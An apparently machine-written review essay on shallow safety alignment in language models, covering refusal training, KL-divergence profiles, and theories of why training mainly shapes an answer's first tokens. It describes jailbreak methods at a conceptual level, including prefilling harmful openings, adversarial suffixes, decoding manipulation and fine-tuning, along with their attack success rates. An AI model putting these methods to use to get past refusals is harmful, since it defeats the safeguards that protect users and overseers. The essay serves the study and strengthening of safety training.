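# Why weakly trained refusals are easier to jailbreak, and how to measure alignment depth

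## What safety training does, and what it means for it to be weak or shallow

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers who put these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and other harm. A jailbreak is any input or manipulation that makes a model with this training comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Refusals can be fragile, and rewording a request or briefly training the model further may be enough to remove them. One explanation is that the safety training was slight, or changed only a small part of what the model does, so a small disturbance undoes it. To test this explanation, researchers first have to define what counts as slight training and what counts as a small disturbance.

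### From a base model to a model that refuses

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

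Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a base version of Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush and then continued with fragments about executive orders, internet gambling and plant varieties. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. A base model treats a harmful request as text to continue too, and pretraining does not single out a refusal as the right continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page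 is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is all training after pretraining, and safety training is the part of it that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training continues on these answers with the same next-token objective as before. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. In safety training, the prompts are harmful requests and the good answers are refusals or cautious replies. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators invented prompts that they thought might draw unsafe text from the model, then wrote the safe answer it should give. This method trains the model to imitate good refusals but gives it no examples of answers to avoid.

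Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on judgments of whole answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Developers usually assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the reward model's score, so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the answers varied and within the range where the scores are accurate. For Llama 2, Meta's developers trained a separate reward model for safety, using comparisons in which annotators picked the safest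 of several answers. An early version of Llama 2 wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, but a version trained with safety RLHF declined.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating and scoring answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can rewrite the RLHF objective as a loss on pairs of answers, one preferred (y_w) and one rejected (y_l):

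loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, β sets how closely the method keeps the model to its starting point, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one complies (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*). For harmless prompts, the data usually pair two helpful answers of different quality. Haldar and colleagues favour pairs in which the rejected answer to a harmless prompt is a refusal, so that the data show both when to refuse and when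 to comply.

These methods are still current practice. Lambert describes post-training in 2026 as supervised fine-tuning, preference training by RLHF or related methods, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning and then DPO for multilingual safety training, on data that include the model's own sampled answers and, for every prompt, one refusal forced by a system instruction. Safety is one subject among many in full post-training. The open recipe for the OLMo 3 models, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows in its experiments, has 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and then 150,000 preference pairs on chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and more. The safety dataset CoCoNot supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs.

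Developers also have a reason to limit safety training, because a model can refuse too much. Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a computer process, which means stopping a program. He attributes such failures to the choice of data and the instructions given at deployment, as well as to the training itself.

### How far training moves a model

The penalty in RLHF is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two next-token distributions P and Q it is

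D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x)/Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens x. The value is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts probability on tokens to which Q gives little.

Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request can start with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, and safety training changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence of the trained model from the base model is then 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.80) = 1.48 − 0.14 = 1.34. Suppose that later in the answer there are again two possible tokens, and the base model gives each 0.50 while the trained model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The divergence there is only about 0.005, so training has changed the first choice a lot but has barely changed the later one.

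KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With the base model as P and the trained model as Q, the divergence for the opening tokens is 1.91 instead of 1.34. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that people in the field often call it one.

### Weak training and shallow training

Safety training is weak when there is little of it or it has little effect, so that refusals are less likely or less secure. In one experiment on Llama 2, Meta's developers trained six models from the same base model, varying only the amount of safety data. Each model was trained on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behaviour, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of roughly 100,000 safety examples. The 1% model's safety training was weak in amount, since it was trained on only about a thousand safety examples.

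Shallow safety training changes only a small part of the model's behaviour, and in the best-known case that part is the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) call a model's safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens of the output, just enough to produce a basic refusal. To test for this, they give the safety-trained model and the base model the same opening of a harmful answer and compute the KL divergence between their next-token distributions, repeating this at each position in the answer. The divergence shows where in the answer training changed the model's predictions.

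A model can therefore refuse every plain request and still lose its refusals to a small change. Imagine that model A refuses 80 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests and model B refuses all 100. This ordinary test shows that A's training is weak, but it can't show whether B's is shallow. If B's training altered only the first token or two of its answers, the rest of its behaviour is close to that of the base model, and it may well comply if an answer happens to open some other way. Qi and colleagues warn that shallow alignment can look safe in testing before release.

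More safety training is not necessarily deeper. If a developer added many examples that all taught the same opening phrase, the training would be strong in amount but could still be shallow.

### Counting failures

A perturbation is a change to the prompt, the start of the answer, the internal activations or the weights. Measuring how often it defeats a refusal requires a judge (a person, another model or a fixed rule) to decide which answers are harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the perturbation yields an answer that the judge counts as harmful. ASR@N allows N attempts per request and counts the attack on that request as successful if any attempt succeeds.

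Qi and colleagues use 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, so 33 harmful answers would be a rate of 10%. They call this rate the ASR when the test includes an attack and the harmfulness rate when it doesn't. Both are needed to judge how much an attack changes a model's behavior. An ASR of 65% is a large increase for a model that answers 2% of plain requests harmfully, but a small one for a model that already answers 60% of them harmfully.

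Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, define a judge as a function that returns 1 when a text gives substantive help with the harmful request and 0 when it does not. They state that the measured rate of harmful outputs depends on the judge, the prompts, the inference mode (for instance, whether the model reasons at length before it answers) and the decoding settings, which are the rules for picking tokens from the distribution. Written-out reasoning may contain harmful help even when the final answer is a refusal, so a judge that reads only the final answer can give a lower rate than one that reads everything in the same outputs. Latif and colleagues also do not count a missing answer as a successful refusal.

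### The claim in a form that can fail

The strength or depth of safety training needs to be measured separately from how easy the model is to jailbreak. If "weak" only meant "easy to jailbreak", the claim that weakly trained models are easier to jailbreak would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Possible measures include the number of safety examples, the share of plain requests that the model refuses, and the KL divergence from the base model at each position. The claim is then that, for a fixed kind of perturbation, a fixed set of requests and a fixed judge, models with weaker or shallower safety training fail under smaller or fewer perturbations.

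Alignment depth is how much of a specified kind of perturbation a model's refusals can withstand. One way to measure it is to increase the perturbation in steps, record the ASR at each step, and note the perturbation size at which the ASR first reaches a threshold such as 50%. If weakly trained refusals are easier to jailbreak, a model with weaker or shallower safety training should reach the threshold at a smaller perturbation. Evidence against this would be a model trained on 1% of the safety data that withstood as much perturbation as one trained on all of it. The choice of threshold is a convention, and if two models' ASR curves cross, a different threshold can reverse their order.

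A fair comparison also has to keep everything else the same, which is hard to do with the models that companies release. Latif and colleagues observe that these can differ in training data, size, objectives and serving settings all at once. Even the two main branches of OLMo 3, which start from the same base model, differ in both data and objectives. A series like the six versions of Llama 2 comes much closer to isolating the effect of safety data.

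### Four places to apply a perturbation

Each of the four places where a perturbation can act has its own natural unit of size.

| Place | What changes | What one can count |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording or form of the request, or text around it | Variations until one succeeds |
| Start of the answer | The first tokens, which the tester fixes before the model continues (prefilling) | Prefilled tokens |
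| Activations | The intermediate values that the network computes while it runs | Size of the disturbance |
| Weights | The network's stored parameters, through further training | Training steps or examples |

Each of these places requires a different kind of access. Any user can change a prompt. Prefilling requires an interface that lets the user write the beginning of the answer, and changing the activations requires access to the running network. Changing the weights requires either a copy of the model or a service that offers fine-tuning.

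Each place therefore gives its own measure of alignment depth, and we can't convert a number of prefilled tokens into a number of training steps. The measures may also rank models differently. For example, a model trained on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals might withstand a long prefilled opening but still lose its refusals after a few steps of fine-tuning, because those examples don't prepare it for a change in its weights.

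Researchers also look for signs of safety training inside a network without disturbing it. Haldar and colleagues, for example, measure how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's hidden representations, the internal values it computes from a prompt. This distance might help predict alignment depth in one of the four places, but it doesn't replace a test there, because it measures how the network separates prompts and not whether its refusals hold up when the network is disturbed.

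## Why refusals depend on the first few words of an answer

The best-known evidence that safety training can be shallow comes from experiments that Qi and colleagues first posted in June 2024. They mainly used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, which are now several generations old. Later researchers have run the central test on newer models, and most of those fail it too.

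### Blocking a whole answer at its first token

Qi and colleagues split a harmful answer h into its first token, h₁, and everything after it, h_>1. For a request x, the probability of the whole answer is then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h_>1 | x, h₁).

Suppose training drives the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never writes this answer on its own. But if someone supplies h₁, the first factor no longer matters, and the model always completes the answer.

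Real training is less extreme, but the same pattern holds with milder numbers. Suppose two models each write a certain harmful answer with probability 0.009. The shallow model writes the first token with probability 0.01 and, given that token, the rest of the answer with probability 0.90. For the deep model, these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.03. Both models write the answer about once in 110 tries, so sampling answers to the plain request won't distinguish them. But once a tester supplies the first token, the shallow model completes the answer 90% of the time and the deep model 3% of the time. Qi and colleagues want training to keep the probability of the rest of the answer low after any number of harmful tokens, or at least after a large number.

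### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Refusals by chat models are formulaic. Given the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, the chat version of Llama 2 began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues tested how much safe behaviour these words can produce by themselves. They started each answer from the base versions of both models with a refusal opening and let the model write the rest. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

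| Opening | Harmful answers, Llama 2 base | Harmful answers, Gemma base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a fixed opening, the Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers to 0% of the same requests, and the Gemma chat model to 2.1%. By this test, fixing the first five words of a base model's answer makes the model about as safe as one with full post-training.

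Refusals probably depend on their first few words because text that starts by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it, and a base model has learned this pattern from pretraining. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the rest of a refusal to autoregressive consistency, roughly a model's tendency to continue in keeping with the text so far. On this account, training only has to produce the opening, and the paper derives from the training gradients why training tends to stop there.

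The experiment shows that a developer could bring harmfulness close to zero by changing only the probabilities of the opening words. It does not show whether real safety training takes this shortcut. The scores also overstate how well a base model refuses, because an answer that starts with "I cannot" and then goes off topic still counts as harmless.

### The KL profile

To find out whether the released chat models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues needed to compare them with their base models in the middle of harmful answers. Chat models rarely write such answers, so the researchers collected one for each of the 330 instructions from a jailbroken version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k of a harmful answer y to a request x, they then computed the KL divergence of the chat model from its base model:

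KL(k) = average of D( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) ).

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the average runs over the harmful answers. The KL profile is this quantity plotted against k. If the profile starts high and then drops, training changed little beyond how answers begin. If it stays high, training also changed the model's predictions deep inside a harmful answer.

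For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the KL profile was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues describe this as training that uses most of its KL "budget" on the opening. Further into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model without refusal training.

However, the profile doesn't show the direction of the change. Qi and colleagues call KL divergence a "neutral measure" because it grows whenever two distributions differ, whether the chat model has moved towards safer or more harmful text. A high value late in the answer therefore doesn't prove that safety training is deep, and one has to read what the model writes to find out.

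### The prefilling curve

Qi and colleagues used the same harmful answers for a test of behaviour. They prefilled the chat model's answer with the first k tokens of the harmful one and had GPT-4 judge the result. The prefilling curve is the ASR as a function of k. Without any prefilled tokens, the ASR for the Llama 2 chat model was close to zero. With them, it was as follows, averaged over three runs:

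| Prefilled tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, Llama 2 chat model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |

The first five tokens, only a few words, account for most of the rise. With a threshold of 50%, this model's alignment depth under prefilling is between 5 and 10 tokens. The curve then flattens, and the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is smaller than the variation between runs. A threshold of 60% would give no depth within the tested range.

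The harmful words that the testers prefilled seldom led GPT-4 to judge an answer harmful by themselves. In the same paper, the tested model had an ASR of only 4.5% with 40 prefilled tokens after further training on recovery examples. This suggests that GPT-4 was reacting to what the model added when it judged answers harmful.

Even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of requests did not get an answer that scored a 5. GPT-4 may have scored some of these answers a 4, and others may be real recoveries. For rough comparison, the Llama 2 base model answered 68.6% of the plain requests harmfully. The chat model may therefore keep some protection beyond the first few words of its answer, but much less than its near-perfect record on plain requests suggests.

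To measure a KL profile, a researcher needs the next-token probabilities of both the chat model and its base model, so in practice this works only for models with published weights. A prefilling curve can also be measured for some closed models. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's interface for Claude allowed prefilling.

Attackers without prefilling access can still influence how an answer begins. In an adversarial suffix attack, an optimization procedure searches for text that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to start by agreeing. Other attacks vary the decoding settings and sample repeatedly until an answer starts without a refusal. On HEx-PHI, the suffix attack reached an ASR of 36.5% against the Llama 2 chat model, and the decoding attack reached 54.9%. Qi and colleagues argue that shallow alignment helps explain why both attacks work and why fine-tuning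 removes refusals so quickly, but they don't claim that it explains every weakness of safety training.

### Tone and format as a rival explanation

Post-training teaches a model to refuse, but it also turns a model that continues web pages into one that addresses a user politely and gets to the point. Much of this shows in the first words of an answer. The KL profile compares a chat model with a base model, so it measures all of these changes together. Suppose post-training taught a model nothing about safety but raised the probability of one friendly opening word from 0.10 to 0.90, with only one other word possible. The divergence at the first token would be 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.10) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.90) = 1.76, which is more than the 1.34 in the earlier example, where training replaced "Sure" with "Sorry".

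Good evidence supports this. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and co-authors, who found in settings unrelated to safety that the differences between base and chat models fade as an answer gets longer. Qi and colleagues also cite Zhang and Wu, who found that fine-tuning adapts a model's topic and style mainly at the beginning of a text.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how format can produce early divergence. In this defence, the model writes an assessment of the request before it decides whether to answer. The aligned and unaligned versions both differed sharply from the base model at the first token, because the base model starts answering at once. They differed from each other throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that records the decision. Comparing them only with the base model would have put the main change in the wrong place.

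*EOPSA* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much divergence can come from style. It sorts the tokens on which a student model and its teacher disagree during safety training. Safety-critical tokens made up 29.0% of the candidates and carried 48.3% of the total KL divergence. The rest, slightly more than half, came from function words and other tokens that the paper treats as stylistic noise. These shares don't carry over directly to Llama 2, because a student and a teacher differ in other ways than a chat model and its base model do, but they show that much of a large KL divergence can come from tokens that have no bearing on safety.

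The objection is therefore right about the KL profile. A partial remedy is to compute a second profile on harmless requests, where changes in tone should appear but changes in refusal should not. *SAVeR²* (2026) does this for a safety method aimed at models that reason before they answer. The trained model's divergence from its reference model stayed high throughout the answer on safety data and very low on general data, so a general change of style can't explain the high divergence. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate safety, because a model can adopt a special tone for refusals.

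The objection applies much less to the prefilling curve, which measures how often answers are harmful, not how their wording differs. Replacing the first five tokens raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 42.1%. If the opening words affected only tone, the model should still have refused, perhaps less politely. The refusal-opening experiment provides evidence from the other direction, since adding a refusal opening makes a base model mostly harmless. Neither result depends on what the KL profile measures.

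Prefilling alone can't show how much of the difference between the chat model and its base model comes from safety training. To measure that, it helps to start with a model that already has a chat format and add only refusals. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Beyond Surface Alignment* as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned four chat models on 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with about 4,500 other examples to preserve ordinary helpfulness, and tested the models on 500 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning.

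| Chat model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Prefilled, before | Prefilled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.4% | 0.2% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 64.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% |

The percentages are shares of requests that led to harmful answers. Mistral, the most telling case, started with weak safety training. Adding refusals eliminated its failures on plain requests, but it still complied in 91.0% of cases when the answer was prefilled with a harmful opening. It had a chat model's tone before and after, so the new refusals were the change that mattered, and their effect hardly extended past the opening. In Llama 2, the extra training doubled the attack success rate under prefilling.

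Gemma fits the pattern less well. It withstood prefilling in more than 80% of cases before the extra training, so a chat model of that generation could keep refusing after a harmful opening. For Llama 2, Qi and colleagues measured between 42.1% and 57.0%, while Xie and colleagues measured 30.1%. The two studies used different requests and prefilled texts, so it is safest to compare models within one study.

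### Prefilling curves for newer models

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) has the most extensive curves. The researchers took harmful answers, averaging more than 3,500 tokens, to the requests in four public test sets, and prefilled up to 2,500 tokens of each. They then let the model continue and searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases. The resulting refusal rate and the ASR need not add up to 100%, because a continuation without a refusal phrase may be incoherent or harmless, and the search can miss a refusal in unusual words.

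On one of the test sets, AdvBench, 25 prefilled tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released with open weights in 2025. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, fell more slowly, but it was below 25% with 100 prefilled tokens. With longer openings, it dropped to between 0% and 15% on all four sets. With 500 prefilled tokens, Google's Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in any set. A version trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61%, so this training moved the point of failure further into the answer but did not remove it.

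*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) also reports that every recent open-weight model in its tests was vulnerable to prefilling.

The models can still detect harm once an answer is under way. In a chat system, special markers separate the user's message from the model's answer, and a model that has learned to refuse has nearly always done so right after these markers. Zhang and colleagues inserted the markers again in the middle of harmful answers and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. Gemma 2 9B, which had almost never refused after 500 prefilled tokens, now refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the requests, depending on the test set. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to at least 90% at every prefill length they tried. In the open models, a linear classifier using the internal activations at the inserted markers could also distinguish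 harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's assessment of harm persists through the answer but doesn't show in normal generation. Alternatively, the inserted markers may make refusing easier because they present the harmful text as a finished message and give the model a new turn to answer, with more harmful text in its context than the original request contained. Both readings tie the refusal to the start of a turn, but they differ on how much of the safety behaviour is already present elsewhere in the answer and only needs a trigger.

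## Why standard training leaves later words unchanged

Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why safety training changes the opening of an answer more than the rest. The coverage explanation is that training almost never puts the model in the middle of a harmful answer, so the model doesn't learn what to do there. The gradient explanation is that later words would get little correction even if training did reach them, because the opening has already settled whether the answer is harmful. Adding harmful openings to the training data should be enough if coverage is the cause, but if the gradient is the cause, developers also have to change what training rewards.

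### Training rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues explain why two common training methods rarely cover what a model should write after a harmful opening. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the answers, and they don't naturally write ones that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model trains on its own answers. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what follows one.

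Suppose a developer samples 100,000 answers to harmful requests during RLHF. If 20% of them open harmfully, 20,000 answers give the model some training in what to write after a harmful opening. If the rate has dropped to 0.01%, only 10 answers do. So as the model gets better at opening with a refusal, it learns less about recovering from a harmful opening.

DPO is less clear-cut because its rejected answers produce a loss in the middle of harmful text. But this loss only makes the harmful words less likely relative to the refusal, and the data contain no refusal that starts partway through a harmful answer.

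*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports an experiment that supports the coverage explanation. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the Llama 2 chat model on the same harmful requests and refusals. The first copy's training answers began with the refusal, while the second's began with a harmful opening and then refused. With 25 prefilled tokens, the first copy had an ASR of 75.3% and the second had 3.8%. With 100 prefilled tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%. Both copies learned the same refusals with the same kind of loss, so the difference came from where in the answer the refusals appeared.

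### Expected harm after each token

The gradient explanation comes from Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* Young assumes that every complete answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, and that training minimizes

λ · (expected harm) + D(P ‖ P_base).

Here P is the model in training, D is its KL divergence from the base model over whole answers, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes harm. This is the RLHF objective with harm in place of low reward.

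Let h_t be the expected harm given the first t tokens, averaged over the model's possible continuations. Before the first token, it is h₀, and after the last token, it is the actual harm score.

In a toy example, a model answers a harmful request in three tokens. It starts with "Sure" (probability 0.80) or "Sorry" (0.20). After "Sure" it writes "here" (0.90) or "but" (0.10), and after "Sorry" it always writes "no". The last token is a full stop or an exclamation mark, with equal probability. The harm score is 1 if the answer starts with "Sure here" and 0 otherwise.

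At the start, expected harm is 0.80 · 0.90 = 0.72. "Sure" raises it to 0.90, and "Sorry" lowers it to 0. After "Sure", "here" raises it to 1, and "but" lowers it to 0. The punctuation mark doesn't change it.

Each token can move the expected harm up or down, but the average move is always zero. For the first token, 0.80 · 0.90 + 0.20 · 0 = 0.72, which is where it started. A sequence with this property is called a martingale:

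E[ h_t | y_<t ] = h_{t−1}.

This holds because h_{t−1} already averages over every possible next token. If the next token raised the expected harm on average, h_{t−1} would already be higher.

Young defines the harm information of a position as the average squared change in expected harm at that position:

I_t = E[ (h_t − h_{t−1})² ].

In the example, I₁ = 0.80 · 0.18² + 0.20 · 0.72² = 0.130, I₂ = 0.80 · (0.90 · 0.10² + 0.10 · 0.90²) = 0.072, and I₃ = 0. They add up to 0.202, which is the variance of the harm score, 0.72 · 0.28. Harm information always adds up to this variance because the changes in a martingale are uncorrelated. It therefore measures how much of the uncertainty about harm each token resolves.

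### Which tokens training corrects

Training lowers expected harm by gradient descent. The gradient measures how much expected harm changes with a small change in each weight. To find how much each position contributes to this gradient, Young uses the score function, ∇ ln P(y_t | y_<t), which is the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability. By a standard identity in reinforcement learning, the gradient of expected harm is the average, over responses, of the harm score times the sum of the score functions at all positions.

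The harm score is h₀ plus the changes at all positions, so one can ask which of these changes matter for the score function at position t. Changes before t don't, because they are already fixed when the model picks token t, and the score function averages to zero over the possible tokens. Changes after t don't either, because they average to zero whichever token the model picked. Only the change at t remains, so the contribution of position t is

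G_t = average over y_<t of Cov( h_t , ∇ ln P(y_t | y_<t) ).

In words, training corrects a choice to the extent that making it differently would change the expected harm.

Suppose each choice in the example has its own weight, equal to the log-odds of one word against the other. For the opening, the score function is 0.20 for "Sure" and −0.80 for "Sorry". The "Sorry" term in the gradient is zero, so the gradient is 0.80 · 0.90 · 0.20 = 0.144. The same calculation gives 0.072 for "here" against "but". For the punctuation, the two terms cancel, so the gradient is zero.

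| | "Sure" or "Sorry" | "here" or "but" | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm information | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.144 | 0.072 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the base model, for small λ | 0.065 λ² | 0.036 λ² | 0 |

Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that fully determines the harm score, which is two in the example. Beyond the horizon, h_t is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero, and the gradient is zero too. If harm is nearly determined, the gradient is small, because its size is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information.

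The last row of the table follows from the KL penalty, which pulls every position back towards the base model, so a position moves away only as far as its gradient pushes it. For small λ, Young shows that the KL divergence at position t is at most proportional to λ² · I_t, where I_t is the harm information at that position. If the opening words decide whether an answer is harmful, we would therefore expect the KL divergence to start high and then drop. Low harm information implies low divergence, but high harm information doesn't guarantee high divergence.

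Young's formula also includes coverage, as the average over the preceding words, y_<t. The gradient for "here" against "but" is 0.80 · 0.09, where 0.80 is the probability of reaching "Sure". If training cuts that probability to 0.05, the gradient falls to 0.0045, even though the second word still determines the outcome once the model has written "Sure". The gradient for the punctuation is zero however often the model reaches it.

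### Does the proof rule out deep alignment?

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality". The paper is purely theoretical, and this conclusion is stronger than its theorems support.

The zero-gradient theorem does not cover the positions where deeper training could make a difference. It applies only beyond the harm horizon, where a refusal would come too late to lower the harm score. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the gradient is exactly zero only if no possible continuation could change that score. If a refusal after a harmful opening would still lower it, the horizon has not been reached. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples seldom gave a harmful answer even after 40 prefilled tokens, so for most requests the horizon was not within those tokens.

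For those positions, we can only make the weaker claim that the gradient is small when the model almost never turns back to refusing. If "but" had a probability of 0.001 after "Sure" instead of 0.10, the gradient for the second word would drop from 0.072 to 0.0008, and training would have very few recoveries to reinforce. More sampling or better data can overcome this practical obstacle.

The result about KL divergence also assumes that λ is small. Without that assumption, the exact minimum of the objective multiplies the probability of every fully harmful answer by e^−λ and rescales the rest. To reduce the Llama 2 base model's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 1%, λ would have to be about 5.4, which is not small. In the three-token example, the same λ would reduce the probability of "here" after "Sure" from 0.90 to 0.04, so the model would recover 96% of the time when a tester supplied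 "Sure".

This contradicts Young's claim that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the standard objective. At the optimum, alignment is deep wherever it is still undecided whether the response will be harmful and the base model has some chance of turning away from harm. If real training leaves alignment shallow at those positions, it has not reached the optimum. One possible reason is poor coverage, because as "Sure" becomes rare, the training updates to the words after it shrink.

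A further problem is that Young's main result treats each position as if it had its own parameters, while a real network uses the same weights throughout the answer. An update that makes a refusal more likely at the start therefore also changes later predictions. Young acknowledges in an appendix that the KL divergence beyond the harm horizon can be above zero, but calls the change irrelevant to safety because it is uncorrelated with expected harm. The lack of correlation is true by definition, because expected harm is constant beyond the horizon, and it doesn't show that refusals there remain as unlikely as before.

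Researchers could test one prediction from the appendix. After a long enough harmful opening, a chat model's next-word predictions should differ from its base model's, but the chat model should be no more likely than the base model to start a refusal. Existing results don't show whether this is true. Xie and colleagues found that a Gemma chat model usually withstood prefilling, but they did not run the same test on its base model.

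*ShallowDefend* offers some evidence that training changes a model most where harm is decided, not simply at the start. With this defence, the effect of training peaked near the decision that the model writes before its reply. One of the paper's two rewards depends only on whether the decision is correct and some reply follows, so the decision almost entirely determines that reward. Even before training, forcing the decision "refuse" produced a safe reply in every case. However, the same pattern would appear if the model had little left to learn once the decision had made the reply predictable.

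Young also assumes that the harm score is accurate. In practice, the score comes from a reward model, which may have its own harm horizon. If the reward model scored answers mainly on their first sentence, RLHF would do little to correct the rest, even where a later refusal would prevent real harm.

### Predictable words and weak gradients

Young's formula averages over answers the model writes itself, so it describes RLHF better than supervised fine-tuning or DPO, which use fixed answers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* analyses those two methods and finds a different reason for weak gradients, which is that the later words of an answer are easy to predict.

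In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token with probability p is −ln p. Training pushes up the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.80 for a token with probability 0.20, but only 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. If a base model already assigns high probability to the words that follow "I cannot" in a refusal, training on those words changes it little. The paper proves that if the base model predicts every later token with near certainty, a limited number of small training steps will leave those predictions almost unchanged.

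The measurements support this only loosely. The researchers took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near certainty that the proof assumes. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and call this a "soft" version of the assumption. But at 0.5 the push from training on each token is still half its maximum, and a refusal has many more later tokens than early ones, so the later tokens' combined gradient could be large.

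This account explains only why a model might learn little from the later words of a response that began as a refusal. Even if the model learned all of those words, it would still have no practice in stopping a harmful answer it had started.

### Do gradients weaken with position?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, trace shallow alignment to next-token training in general. They argue that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which weakens their training signal, while early tokens affect all later predictions and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss. They call the resulting undertraining of later positions incomplete safety learning.

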